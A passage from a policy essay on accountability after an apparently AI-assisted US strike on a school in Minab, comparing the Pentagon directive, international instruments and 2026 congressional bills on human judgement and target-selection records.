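The Pentagon has not given that explanation. In March, Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would investigate. Fox News reported his promise that "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." The report is still unpublished. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) cites officials involved in the inquiry who said that the military knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is Iran's state broadcaster and has an obvious interest in the story,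 but the Pentagon could most easily correct any errors by publishing its findings.

The United States has admitted such mistakes much faster in the past. TRT Haber's *ABD, İran'da okulun vurulmasına yönelik sessizliğini koruyor*, a Turkish report from about two months after the strike, lists three examples. The military acknowledged within five days that its own chain of command had decided on the Kunduz strike. It took three weeks to admit and apologise for a drone strike that killed a family in Kabul in 2021. In 1991 the government acknowledged from the start that it had bombed a Baghdad shelter full of civilians. Charles Blaha, a former State Department official, suggested that officials were reluctant to contradict President Trump, who had blamed Iran on 7 March without offering evidence. None of the earlier cases involved a system like Maven, so AI does not explain the difference.

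Palantir's denial of responsibility seems correct about who maintained the database, but an inquiry could search the company's contracts and manuals for any promise that Maven would flag old data. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reviewed the department's work on civilian harm. Such a review can show whether offices have the staff and procedures they need, but it does not decide who was at fault for a particular strike.

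Nobody is publicly known to have been held accountable for the deaths so far. The Pentagon has not named a responsible commander or announced a dismissal or court-martial. Relatives of the dead would also have little chance of success in American courts. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear claims from the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory destroyed by US missiles in 1998, because it considered the decision to strike a political question.

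### Existing rules on human judgement

Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires the US military to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and training, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. The directive does not define "appropriate". It also does not cover decision support, so it hardly applies when an officer uses Maven to choose a building and then orders an ordinary missile strike.

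The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews afterwards. Unless the update widens the directive's scope, even much stricter wording on human judgement would not cover the software that ranks targets. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting certain obligations. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that these obligations concern Americans' privacy and civil liberties. The clause therefore offers little to foreign civilians.

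The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, covers decision support as well as weapons. Unusually, it names automation bias. It says that people who use or approve the use of military AI should have enough training to understand its limits, make judgements that fit the context and reduce the risk of this bias. But the declaration is voluntary and does not specify how a state should show that the training works. A government could comply by giving a one-hour lecture, though the experiments give little reason to think that would help.

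The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has worked on a draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft deals with autonomous weapons, so it does not cover systems that only recommend targets. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what to do with this work. Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter that summarises press reports, says nearly 100 nations wanted legally binding rules quickly. The chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding instrument.

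The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Its chair, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, said some countries had rejected the word "negotiate". The mandate requires consensus, so any member can block the result, and the instrument may not be legally binding. Even a strong instrument would probably not affect most of today's AI-assisted targeting, because a person still approves the strikes.

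### What the American bills would add

Congress is considering rules that could produce more evidence. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes provisions that the Senate Armed Services Committee put into its version of the annual defence bill in June. The provisions would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement and require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

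*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) credits the provision to Senator Mark Kelly. The Arms Control Association traces most of the wording to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts of Kelly's own bill added. The provision would put Directive 3000.09 into law, which would limit how far the Pentagon could weaken it in a revision. Kelly voted against the full defence bill because of its cost and what he saw as the administration's lack of transparency.

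Three other Democratic senators introduced separate bills, which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, has summarised. Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would give a designated commander ultimate authority over any use of force with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar autonomous systems from carrying out lethal strikes without human authorisation. Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act would require senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI. All three bills would also restrict the use of AI in nuclear decisions.

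| Rule | Does it cover decision support? | What people must do | What record must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment"; review some weapons before use | Tests and reviews of the weapon |
| Political Declaration | Yes, but it is voluntary | Train users to understand AI's limits and reduce automation bias | Documentation that defence staff can audit |
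| UN expert group's draft | No | Keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Not settled |
| Senate committee text | Partly, since lawmakers want to include mission planning | Supervise systems and be able to intervene | Data and logic of target selection; incidents and near misses |
| HALO Act | Probably only as part of a weapon system | Keep a designated commander in authority | Decision-making and target selection, for review after an attack |
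| AI Guardrails Act | No | Authorise lethal strikes by autonomous systems | None in MeriTalk's summary |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Possibly, for "high-consequence actions" | Obtain senior approval | None in MeriTalk's summary |

The AI Guardrails Act and the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act mainly require an approval. Senior approval is a stronger check if the officer has more time and can get independent evidence, but senior officers approved the list that included the Minab school. Directive 3000.09 requires useful evidence about the weapon's performance, but none about what an officer considered before a particular strike.

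The HALO Act comes closest to requiring evidence of judgement, because its records would cover how people made the decision as well as how the system selected the target. It would also protect people who report misuse or safety concerns, and require a new review when a system's AI changes significantly. The Senate text is stronger on recording what the system did. Its logs might have shown why the school was on the list, but not whether anyone had opened a recent image of it. A unit could satisfy the wording of either rule by having an officer tick "reviewed" on a form.

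A better record would show which evidence the reviewer opened, for how long, and what they concluded in their own words. Reviewers should have to explain approving a recommendation as fully as rejecting one. Auditors would need access to the records and a way to test them, such as planting known errors. None of the bills is reported to require such a test. The Senate text assigns the testing of covered systems to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

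The House version of the defence bill is less ambitious but may cover more software. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a programme to identify, track and fix problems with AI systems throughout the department. The programme would probably cover the false report about the Chinese ship, even though no autonomous weapon was involved. The bill would also create a framework for deploying AI models faster.

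### The defence bill in December 2026

None of these American proposals is law. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, as Williams reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). The Senate did not vote on its committee's version because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the Iran war. Staff from both chambers still began merging the two bills in September, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

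On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune began the process for a Senate vote on a package that might include the defence bill. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* that senators were still negotiating, with government funding due to run out on 11 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators expected to release the final text within days. As of 5 December, it was not clear whether the provisions on human responsibility and target records were still in the bill.

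### The military's objections

Pentagon leaders want rules they can change quickly. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Emil Michael told a Senate hearing in May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", citing the threat from adversaries and lessons from the Iran war. He expected the policy to change more often. A statute is harder to revise than a directive, and no single requirement suits both a strike on a factory and a ship under missile attack. These are good reasons to write separate rules for urgent decisions, but weaker reasons to leave all the rules to the department, which can relax its own policy when it becomes inconvenient.

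Supporters of the present arrangement also say the military already has a system of accountability. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess a memorandum that places responsibility for AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Commanders know their operations better than a regulator would, and they can act at once. But in the Minab case, the chain of command has investigated itself for about nine months without telling the public who was responsible.

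The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Anthropic had objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

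Officers could reasonably object that records take time and that an enemy might steal them. The Pentagon could classify the records and let inspectors and congressional committees read them. Software can log which images a reviewer opened, and this delays no one, even during a missile attack. Writing a reason for each approval would take longer, but at the pace of the Iran war, two minutes per target would have added only about 11 hours of staff time a day.
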